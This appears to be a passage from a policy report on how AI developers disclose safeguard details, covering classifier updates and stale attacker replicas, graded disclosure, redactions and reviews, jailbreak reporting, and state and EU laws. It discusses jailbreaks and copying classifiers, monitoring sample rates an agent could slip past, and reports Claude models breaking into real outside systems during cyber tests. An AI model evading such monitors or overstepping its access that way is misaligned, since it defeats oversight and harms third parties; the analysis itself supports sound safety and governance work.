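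Access has also depended on where people work. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, only a set of US organizations could use it. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to select institutions that have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before approving them. A pharmacology student whose university has no such agreement is unlikely to qualify.

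*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the American security non-profit NTI, recommends that developers match restrictions to each tool's risk, and that platforms hosting the tools maintain equity as well as access. By that standard, a program that starts with a few large institutions is defensible for the most dangerous abilities but hard to justify for milder ones. Vetting should be judged by how often people misuse approved accounts, but these programs are too new to have produced much evidence about that.

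### Updates and stale replicas

A developer can also let outsiders copy the safeguard, then change the original. Anthropic says in *Voluntary commitments* that it regularly updates its classifiers and other detection methods in response to how people use its models. Each update makes existing replicas less accurate.

The August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent. Anthropic spent several weeks describing harmless uses in detail in the new constitution, with advice from internal and external experts, and checked that the retrained classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. After the update, Fable 5 could help people interpret lab results or understand their symptoms, while professional biology research still went to Opus 5.

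If the new classifier blocked nothing that the July version allowed, it would block only about 15 of every 100 biology requests that a perfect replica of the July version blocked. The replica would then be nearly useless for predicting what Fable 5 refuses in biology.

The July replica could still be useful to an attacker. On the same assumption, every request that got past it, including any jailbreak, would also get past the August classifier. The update helped customers and made replicas out of date, but it would not have fixed any weaknesses. Retraining can fix them when that is its purpose. For example, the cyber classifier Anthropic introduced in June, after a report of a bypass, blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time.

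Smaller updates add up more slowly. Suppose that each one reverses 5 percent of the target's borderline decisions, chosen at random, and that the only possible decisions are "allow" and "block". A replica that was right about a request then has a 5 percent chance of becoming wrong, and one that was wrong has a 5 percent chance of becoming right by accident. This gives:

> New agreement = 0.95 × old agreement + 0.05 × (100% − old agreement)

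| Updates since the copy | Decisions never reversed | Agreement of a replica that began at 100% | Agreement of a replica that began at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 86.0% |
| 2 | 90.3% | 90.5% | 82.4% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 86.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 81.5% | 82.8% | 76.2% |

After four updates, the perfect replica agrees with the target on 82.8 percent of borderline requests. If borderline requests make up 2 percent of traffic and the other decisions don't change, the replica still agrees with the target on about 99.7 percent of traffic.

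The calculation assumes that each update changes 5 percent of decisions, independently of the others. If no request were affected twice, agreement would fall to 80 percent after four updates. If every update reversed the decisions on the same requests, agreement would be back at 100 percent after the fourth. Real updates are not random. The August update changed decisions mostly in one direction and was concentrated on everyday health questions.

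Weaknesses may last longer than these figures suggest. Even if every update had an independent 5 percent chance of closing each weakness, an attacker who knew of ten would almost certainly have at least one left after four updates. One may be enough to get past the safeguard. Retraining on much the same examples could close even fewer weaknesses, so updates work best when they target particular ones.

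Frequent changes also inconvenience honest users. An auditor's findings go out of date as quickly as an attacker's replica, and a customer's software that worked in July may have requests blocked in October. Developers could reduce this disruption by announcing when a classifier changes, which would tell imitators little they couldn't find out themselves. If an update reverses the classifier's decisions on 5 percent of borderline requests, someone who resends 60 old ones has about a 95 percent chance of noticing at least one change.

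A patient outsider can copy the safeguard again after each update. If copying takes three days and the developer updates once a month, the replica is out of date only about a tenth of the time. Updates are a better defense against people who work from documents alone, because these people don't see any of the updated safeguard's decisions. Everyone else has to send the target more requests, which gives the developer another chance to notice them. The prober who needed 43 accounts for the first copy would need 43 more after each update, or 172 more over four updates. Getting that many accounts is a serious obstacle for a lone hobbyist but a minor expense for an operation that already runs thousands of fake ones.

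## Who sees which details: the public, reviewers and governments

A developer can show a safeguard detail to a few people instead of publishing it or keeping it secret. In the earlier training set example, sharing the set with a few vetted reviewers gave half the benefit of publication at about a hundredth of the risk. Graded disclosure applies this idea to the whole safeguard stack by sharing each detail with the widest audience that can use it without adding more risk than benefit.

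To apply the rule, a developer compares each audience with the next smaller one, not with total secrecy. Suppose a developer knows exactly how often its biology classifier blocks harmless questions in each of 30 languages. In this example, with invented amounts, showing the exact rates to reviewers adds $1 million in expected benefit and $100,000 in expected harm. Publishing rounded rates adds another $500,000 in benefit and $200,000 in harm, and publishing the exact rates adds a further $300,000 in benefit and $900,000 in harm. Full publication is better than secrecy, with $1.8 million in total benefit and $1.2 million in total harm. But publishing only the rounded rates, while showing reviewers the exact ones, doubles the net benefit from $600,000 to $1.2 million.

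### Ten details on four levels

Four levels are enough for most purposes:

- Public: anyone can read the detail in full.
- Redacted public: anyone can read a version without the sensitive specifics, and can see that something is missing.
- Confidential: chosen reviewers, government bodies or other developers see the detail under an agreement.
- Internal: only the developer's own staff see it.

The table assigns ten details to these levels. The assignments are judgments, and a developer with better evidence about the risks might assign some of them differently.

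| Detail | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which layers the stack has | Public | Customers notice most of them in ordinary use |
| Topics that the classifiers cover | Public | Customers have to plan around them, and attackers can find them with a few requests |
| Number of serious jailbreaks reported, and time taken to fix them | Public | The totals show how well the safeguards hold up without revealing a technique |
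| False positive rates by topic and language | Redacted public | Rounded rates are enough for customers, while exact ones help an imitator calibrate a replica |
| Threat scenarios | Redacted public | The general danger explains the safeguards, but the specifics could suggest an attack |
| Full constitution of the deployed classifier | Confidential | Reviewers need it to judge the classifier's scope, and it would spare imitators much guesswork |
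| A jailbreak that still works | Confidential | The affected developers can fix it, and anyone else could use it |
| Gaps in offline review | Confidential | Attackers can't easily observe them, and a reviewer may know how to close them |
| Names of customers exempt from the classifiers | Internal | Thieves would know whose credentials to steal |
| The classifier's parameters | Internal | A reviewer can test the classifier without taking a copy |

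The arguments for and against publishing are most evenly balanced for the constitution. Anthropic published the constitutions of its research classifiers, and the prototype in the 2025 public challenge was still hard to beat. But publishing the deployed constitution would show how the safeguard treats dual-use cases that public documents leave unclear.

The exempt customers are an easier case. In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic lists the theft of an exempt customer's API key (the credential that gives software access to the model) as one way around its safeguards. It pays outside firms to search black markets for such keys.

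Anthropic now publishes the list of topics in more detail than an imitator could have expected in 2025. In July 2026 it released examples of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should block, such as ransomware and exploit development, and what they should allow, such as fixing known flaws or studying for a security certificate. For milder dual-use work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, Anthropic expects to allow many requests but still blocks "a large fraction", so the examples leave that part of the boundary vague.

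### What companies remove

The internal version of Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report gives more detail than the public one on proprietary information, information that could help threat actors, and preliminary analyses. Only the second of these has to do with safety. Being unfinished is a poor reason to keep an analysis from a reviewer, who may be able to help finish it.

Because of the redactions, the public has to take Anthropic's word on two of the seven criteria that its policy at the time set for the safeguards. An appendix lists the evidence for each criterion, but for threat modeling it gives only a note that the details are internal. For models that run on a partner's platform, Anthropic keeps its documentation private "for confidentiality reasons".

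Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has since made redaction a regular procedure. Version 3.0, from February, commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months with minimal redactions. It lists four grounds for redaction (legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and privacy), but the list is explicitly incomplete, so it does little to limit what the company can redact.

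Anthropic's August 2026 risk report discloses the rates at which the company samples its own internal use of its models for offline monitoring. A security blogger's commentary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reproduces them. For one kind of traffic the rate is 0.2 percent, from which anyone can calculate that if an AI agent makes 100 such calls, the monitor has only an 18 percent chance of seeing any of them. Anthropic also discloses that the monitoring has simple off switches, but describes them only in the unredacted version. It wants to keep the descriptions out of search indexes and training data, partly to hide them from the models being monitored. The redaction is frustrating but sensible, because outsiders can judge the monitoring from the rates, and describing the off switches would mainly help someone evade it.

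Anthropic lists ten controls that protect the model's parameters and redacts its caveats on six of them without identifying which six, so a reader has to treat all ten as doubtful. Identifying the six and redacting only the caveats would have been more informative, though it might also have helped thieves choose which controls to attack.

OpenAI also withholds some material, such as its biological scenarios for Astra, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) notes that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's August account of its own failures. Outsiders therefore have much less information for judging what OpenAI or Google leaves out.

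### Reviewers who read the redacted passages

At least one outside organization has checked Anthropic's redactions and published its conclusion. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that its models might sabotage human work. Anthropic (2025) had removed text from the public version if it would increase the risk of misuse, or if it was commercially sensitive and of too little public benefit. It gave the full text to METR and an internal team, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. METR (2025) found them justified on balance.

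METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, from which Anthropic had removed five passages, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR judged each redaction by its scope, its stated reason, the balance between company and public interests, and whether it affected any disagreement between METR and Anthropic. It concluded that disclosing the passages would have done Anthropic some harm without giving the public much more information about the risk. It also made some small corrections, noting that one "intellectual property" passage was really just commercially sensitive and that Anthropic could have published part of another with little harm to itself.

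This is good evidence that the redactions in that report were honest. It is weaker evidence about safeguard stacks, because both reports are about what a model might do on its own initiative, not whether people can misuse it.

METR also judged only the passages that Anthropic had marked. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions privately, and METR did not review whether those answers belonged in the public report. In one answer that the public report left out, Anthropic said that a published test of covert sabotage had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 probably performs worse on it than reported. Private answers also led METR to drop or soften several criticisms, and the public can't examine the reasons.

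Most of these reports don't require outside review. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy required one only if a report was significantly redacted and covered a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The second condition concerns the speed of AI research, so Anthropic could have heavily redacted an account of its biology safeguards for a less capable model without triggering a review. Anthropic's own leadership and oversight bodies decided whether a report was significantly redacted.

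In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request a review and approve the reviewers. The Trust had not requested one for the August report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, an otherwise fairly favorable commentary, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that in the Trust's place he would at least request one next time.

### The Fable 5 bypass

In June 2026, Anthropic took two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline for nearly three weeks after a confidential report about a safeguard. Three days after their release, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 12 the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside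 the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. Anthropic reports that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. It still trained the new cyber classifier described earlier to block the technique. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, found both versions extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

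Some of the confidential sharing worked well. Anthropic publicly described the technique only in outline, while the people who could fix the problem or test the fix had the details. Each side could also bring evidence the other lacked.

But the parties had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the order shut down two models over a technique that gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic made the comparison itself, and customers who lost access couldn't check it. A government that receives an alarming report about a three-day-old model also has some reason to act before running comparisons.

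Anthropic has since promised to give designated government partners early access to any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards. It will also notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them independently. Officials would then at least know the safeguards before the next alarming report.

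### A scale for jailbreaks

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic was already working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common severity scale. It has since published an early draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

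- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models.
- Breadth: how many different offensive tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill someone needs to turn it into an attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The scores add up to a provisional level. Graders can raise it, for example if no quick fix exists, but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

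Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. By the same logic, the technique in the Amazon report would probably score at or near CJS-0, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is correct. Outsiders can check such a comparison by running the same task on the other models, if they know the task.

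The scale suits graded disclosure because a developer can publish a jailbreak's level without publishing the jailbreak. But it also gives researchers an incentive to publish their techniques. A technique can score zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, but it gets the maximum score if it is posted online. Anthropic plans to respond faster to higher levels, so a researcher who wants a quick fix could get a higher rating by publishing the technique. Developers could remove this incentive by setting deadlines for confidential reports as if the technique were already public.

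### Outsiders who find a flaw

Amazon is a large company and one of Anthropic's partners. An independent researcher with the same finding might have had trouble getting anyone to read it, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Rich Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests safeguards for developers and governments. They describe the following routes as of August 2026.

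| Developer | Route for reporting a jailbreak | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons-related | Bounty program for accepted applicants | Non-disclosure agreement, even for fixed flaws |
| Anthropic, cyber (Fable 5) | Open to anyone | Unpaid; no such agreement; publication after agreeing on timing |
| OpenAI, weapons-related | Bounty program for accepted applicants | Non-disclosure agreement covering all findings |
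| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal form in the product | No promise of action |
| SpaceXAI | An email address | None stated |
| Meta | None: its disclosure program excludes jailbreaks | None |

Barton-Cooper tried the SpaceXAI address in October 2025 with a universal jailbreak and evidence of extremely dangerous answers. He received only an automated reply.

Google argues that disclosure programs are the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing one takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that defenders can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Anthropic's experiment with retraining a classifier on variations of known jailbreaks supports their reply. Even when a fix does take that long, Google would presumably want to know about the flaw.

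The non-disclosure agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic are meant to stop researchers from publishing a jailbreak before the company has fixed it. But they last indefinitely, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether someone who reports a jailbreak to one company may then warn another whose model has the same weakness. Under graded disclosure, the other company should be told, because it could use the warning and poses little extra risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an information-sharing agreement that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and could fill this gap, though outsiders don't know how much the companies use it.

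Anthropic calculated in 2025 that its top bounty came to $520 an hour for a jailbreak that took a skilled person 50 hours. Only researchers the company has accepted can earn it.

Parsons (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*, quotes the view of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that open programs bring in more varied reports, while invitation-only ones make risks easier to manage. The Centre suggests that a hybrid may be best, in which anyone can take part and trusted testers get extra access. Parsons suggests that a company could open a narrowly defined program to everyone and use it to find people to invite to a private one. This is reasonable, although he has a commercial interest in the spread of such programs as an executive at Intigriti, which runs them.

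Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to accept reports all year and publish the standard they use to grade them. Non-disclosure agreements would still cover full prompts and harmful outputs. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix is made or a set period has passed, and could tell governments and other affected developers immediately.

For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive and grade reports, alert every affected company, and publish how often jailbreaks occur and how long fixes take. The CERT Coordination Center, based at a software engineering institute, has played this role for ordinary software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the Center's existing process, though it depends on developers choosing to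 respond.

Both authors find jailbreaks for a living and would benefit from these changes, but their case doesn't depend much on trusting them, because anyone can read the terms they object to. A harder problem is that a clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for several companies' models at once. That would make it a tempting target, so it would need very good security.

### Who picks the judges

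In a confidential review, the company chooses who sees the hidden material and which questions they may ask, so it can pick friendly reviewers and hide a weak safeguard.

Anthropic's rules address part of this, though they can't stop a reviewer from hoping to be invited back. A reviewing organization can't have a financial interest in the company, and its success shouldn't depend entirely on work for Anthropic and similar firms. It can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic handled the review.

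METR's record is fairly reassuring on this point. It agreed with Anthropic that the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it found significant problems with the reasoning behind two of the company's four main claims. It was unsure whether one of them, that the model could not hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests, was true. When METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in another Anthropic report, it expected the company to revise the public version to match METR's updated findings. But almost all the evidence so far comes from METR, and other reviewers may be less candid.

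The August risk report is more troubling. Anthropic had Mythos 5 review the draft with access to internal documents and Slack channels, and published the review. According to The Next Web, Mythos 5 wrote that Anthropic had entirely removed one of the most informative incidents about its models' alignment, when it could have described the incident in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but left the incident out. A company's own AI system is hardly an independent reviewer, and there is no outside review of the report to settle whether the redaction was justified.

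Some gaps in safeguards stay hidden because the company doesn't know about them. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the classifiers also switched off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. Its February risk report did not cover these platforms, so even a hostile reviewer with the full text would have found nothing about them to question.

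Reviewers therefore need access to records and systems as well as documents. Another set of incidents shows how such access can help. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In a follow-up letter from the office of Rep. Casar (2026), members of the US Congress complained that the company had not fully answered whether these were the only cases. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic (2026) found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that its search had missed.

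Confidential review does more good than its critics say, even when the company picks the reviewer. METR published its disagreements, and preparing records for the review exposed a mistake that Anthropic's own search had missed. But the critics are right that a company shouldn't also decide whether a review happens. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's new power is only a modest improvement, because the Trust is part of Anthropic's governance and hasn't yet used that power on a risk report. An outside body that could order a review and choose the reviewer would be a much better safeguard against a company with something to hide.

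## What laws and commitments require developers to publish

Four recent texts limit what AI developers can keep secret about their safeguards: Illinois's SB 315, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. From 2028, SB 315 will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year, though they will still choose the auditor.

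The three state laws share most of their wording. They cover models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and their main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a transparency report with each new model.

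The EU code is voluntary. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, or they can show this another way, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed its obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

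### The redaction rules side by side

The table draws directly on four texts: AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025).

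| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Start of 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | July 2025, for companies that sign |
| What developers must publish about safeguards | How they approach "applying mitigations", and summaries of risk assessments | The same, but the framework must describe this "in detail" | The same as California, plus a redacted audit report | "High-level descriptions", if needed to assess or reduce risks |
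| Grounds for withholding | Redactions "necessary to protect" trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws | The same | The same | Removals "to not undermine the effectiveness" of safeguards, or to protect sensitive commercial information |
| Duty to explain a redaction | Yes: its "character and justification", as far as the reason for secrecy allows | The same | The same | None stated |
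| Who sees the full version | No outsider by right; the developer must keep it for five years | No outsider by right, though the state may add rules | The auditor | The EU's AI Office |

None of the four texts requires a developer to publish a classifier's constitution, training examples or thresholds. The public disclosures they require mostly concern what this report calls scope and structure, which Anthropic and OpenAI already publish.

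The state laws' definition of catastrophic risk also treats biology and cybersecurity differently. Expert-level help with a biological weapon counts, so a biology classifier is clearly among the mitigations a framework must cover. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. A classifier that stops human hackers from getting help with an exploit may therefore fall partly outside the publication duties, even though Anthropic and OpenAI treat it as a major safeguard.

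New York's law was originally stricter. Its first version, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, had its own definition of "appropriate redactions". According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, it would have required developers to give their safety protocols to the authorities, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first offense. The final text limits the penalty for a first violation to $1 million, and the state office that runs the program may consider requiring developers to submit their frameworks.

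### What the Illinois auditor can see

The Illinois auditor has a legal right to unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, and to any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive documents on the developer's premises, and can forbid copies and notes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result.

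The audit checks whether the developer has followed the law, which includes following its own framework. It doesn't directly check whether the safeguards are effective. If a framework promises only to test classifiers regularly, a developer could pass by regularly testing a weak classifier. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, which may reveal problems such as a classifier that nobody is responsible for. Such an assessment could have helped with the contractor platforms where Anthropic's biology classifiers were switched off for almost a year.

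The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials also get the redacted copy. If they ask for access to the report, the developer may still redact it on the usual grounds. Yet another part of the law exempts any unredacted audit report the officials hold from freedom of information requests, and the law doesn't specify how they would get one. They might obtain it in a lawsuit, or a developer might choose to hand it over.

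### What the EU's AI Office can see

Companies that sign the EU code disclose much more to the government than to the public. By the time a model goes on the market, the developer must send the AI Office a report on it. The developer can't redact this report unless national security laws require redaction. In some cases, the developer can send the report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version first.

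The report has to describe every safety mitigation and its limitations. It must also include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, the topics the model should refuse, and the system prompt. The AI Office can ask for a more detailed description of the mitigations, but Samwald and colleagues do not specify how detailed, so a developer could argue about whether it has to include the full classifier constitution.

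This arrangement is close to the confidential level described in the previous section, with a public body as the reader. It works only if that body has people who can understand the reports. When the code came out, its chairs urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff, and warned that existing pay and recruitment rules would make it hard to hire top experts.

### The White House Accord and NIST's advice

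The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gives the US government no comparable right to unredacted reports. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) The companies agreed to internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

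On December 3 the companies and the administration's AI task force set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) also mentions a January date for board reviews.

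Little is known about how much these auditors will see. Because the accord is nonbinding, it can't give them a legal right to a classifier's constitution or error rates. Their access will depend on the contract each company signs, and perhaps on the new control standards. The companies are to hire their auditors a month before those standards are due, so an auditor who wants broad access should ask for it in the contract.

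The public may not learn much from federal testing either. Tech Policy Press's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* mentions reports that the administration has told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its assessments of models. The Center could still find a serious weakness and get the developer to fix it, but outsiders would have to rely on the developer's account.

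NIST, which houses the Center, has also drafted voluntary guidance on managing the risk that people will misuse AI models. The draft encourages developers to be appropriately transparent about this risk, which leaves them to judge which details are safe to share. It can't add to the legal grounds for redaction, but it could matter indirectly because the state laws require each framework to describe how the developer incorporates national standards.

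### One developer, one error rate

Suppose a developer tests its biology classifier on 1,000 harmful requests, of which 900 are straightforward and 100 are hard, perhaps because they disguise their purpose. The classifier blocks 99 percent of the straightforward requests and 60 percent of the hard ones, or 95.1 percent overall. The developer wants to publish that it has a biology classifier but withhold that it misses 40 percent of the hard requests.

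In California, the developer can probably leave a number out of what it publishes. It must summarize its risk assessments and their results, but the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee.

It is less clear whether the developer would have to disclose that it left something out. If it blacks out the error rate in a document before publishing it, it must describe and justify the redaction. But SB 53 doesn't define "redaction", so this requirement may not apply to a summary that never included the number. A developer that wants to avoid questions therefore has an incentive to omit details instead of redacting them.

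A developer that redacts the rate needs a legal ground. Public safety is the most natural one, since attackers who saw a 40 percent miss rate would learn that disguising their requests is worth the effort. But the rate would do little to help anyone build a replica unless they also had the hard examples, so the argument for secrecy is stronger if the examples come from a public test set. An imitator could then use the rate to adjust a replica's threshold. Trade secrecy is another possible ground, but cybersecurity is doubtful because the law refers to the developer's own cybersecurity and a biology classifier mainly protects other people.

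Redactions also have to be "necessary". A critic could argue that the developer needs to withhold only the exact figure and could safely disclose that the classifier does much worse on hard requests. No official has to approve the redaction beforehand, so this dispute would probably be settled only if the state's attorney general sued.

The law sets a firmer limit by banning developers from making materially misleading claims about how they manage catastrophic risk, although it protects statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. If the developer in the example announced that its classifier "blocks 95 percent of harmful biology requests", the claim would be true of its test set but would give a poor idea of what happens when a determined attacker sends only hard requests. A developer that knew about the 40 percent miss rate would have trouble defending the claim as reasonable,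 and would run much less legal risk by saying only that the classifier exists.

New York's law differs from California's in requiring the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles mitigations, which might include how well they work. But test results fit better in the transparency report, which needs only summaries. The law's redaction clause and ban on misleading statements are almost the same as California's.

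In Illinois, whether a developer redacts or omits information also affects what the auditor can see. If the developer redacts the error rate from a published document, the auditor is entitled to the original. If the document never included the number, the auditor can demand it only if it is reasonably necessary for the audit. It clearly would be if the developer had promised in its framework to keep the miss rate below some limit. Without such a specific promise, the developer could argue that the auditor doesn't need the number.

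A company that signs the EU code can leave a safeguard's miss rate out of its public summary without explaining the omission, because publishing the rate might make the safeguard less effective. But it would find it very hard to keep the rate from the AI Office, because a 40 percent miss rate is a limitation of a safety mitigation and probably also a relevant evaluation result.

The accord gives nobody a legal right to see the exact miss rate, though an outside auditor might see it under contract. A developer could satisfy the stricter reading of all these texts with a short public note: "Our classifier misses considerably more of the hardest requests. We are withholding the exact rate because it could encourage attackers, and we have shown it to our auditor." Attackers would learn very little from the note, and customers and researchers would know what to ask about.

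### The complaint that the clauses are too loose

One objection to the redaction clauses is that the developer decides what to hide, and in California and New York nobody outside the company routinely checks. The law firm Akerman observes that neither state yet has a clear way to verify that a developer is following its own framework. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) similarly sums up part of the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves".

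The duty to explain redactions is of limited help. Developers must explain a redaction only as far as the reason for secrecy allows, so they can say that even describing the missing passage would be dangerous. The trade secret ground is also broad, and most of the redactions METR reviewed in the Opus 4.6 report protected intellectual property, not public safety. METR could vouch for them only because Anthropic let it read the redacted passages.

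Penalties are small for companies this large. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any developer subject to the main duties. The laws also penalize a developer for breaking its own framework, which rewards vague promises. A company can be fined for exceeding a promised miss rate of 5 percent, so it is safer promising "robust" classifiers, a commitment it can hardly be shown to have broken.

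The complaint can be overstated, however, because SB 53 bars developers from stopping or punishing safety staff who report a suspected violation to the attorney general. An employee who thinks a redaction hides a weak safeguard can report it there. The clauses are also stricter than the one in another Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would let developers redact "proprietary information", a term that could cover almost anything a company writes about its own products.

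On balance, the complaint is right about California and New York. The best remedy would be to let someone independent read the full documents, because developers would still interpret tighter wording themselves. Illinois and the EU already provide for independent review in different ways. New York's office could move toward it by using its power to require developers to submit their frameworks, if it asked for unredacted copies.

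### The complaint that disclosure exposes defenses

Particle News' *Illinois passes SB315 requiring annual third-party audits for frontier AI* reports that trade groups warned that the audits could expose sensitive systems and called for national standards instead. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose systems the auditors would examine, supported the bill.

The warning is a weak objection to the public disclosures these laws require. Those disclosures are mostly descriptions that outsiders could already get from system cards, and developers may redact whatever they must to protect public safety. The evidence on replicas doesn't suggest that a general description of a biology classifier would help anyone copy its decisions.

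This argument is stronger against confidential access. An auditor who sees a safeguard stack's constitution, error rates and known weaknesses would be a valuable target for thieves, and each additional reader adds to the risk. If five organizations held the same document and each had an independent 1 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 4.9 percent. On-site reading and bans on copying reduce this risk, but an auditor could still reveal what they remember.

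That is a good reason to have one thorough audit that several governments accept, but not a good reason to have none. Illinois law allows for this. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the state must designate any federal requirements that are at least as strict as its own, and developers can then comply with the Illinois law by meeting those requirements. To qualify, the federal rules would have to require independent audits. The accord in its present form probably wouldn't qualify, because it doesn't require anything, but a binding version might.
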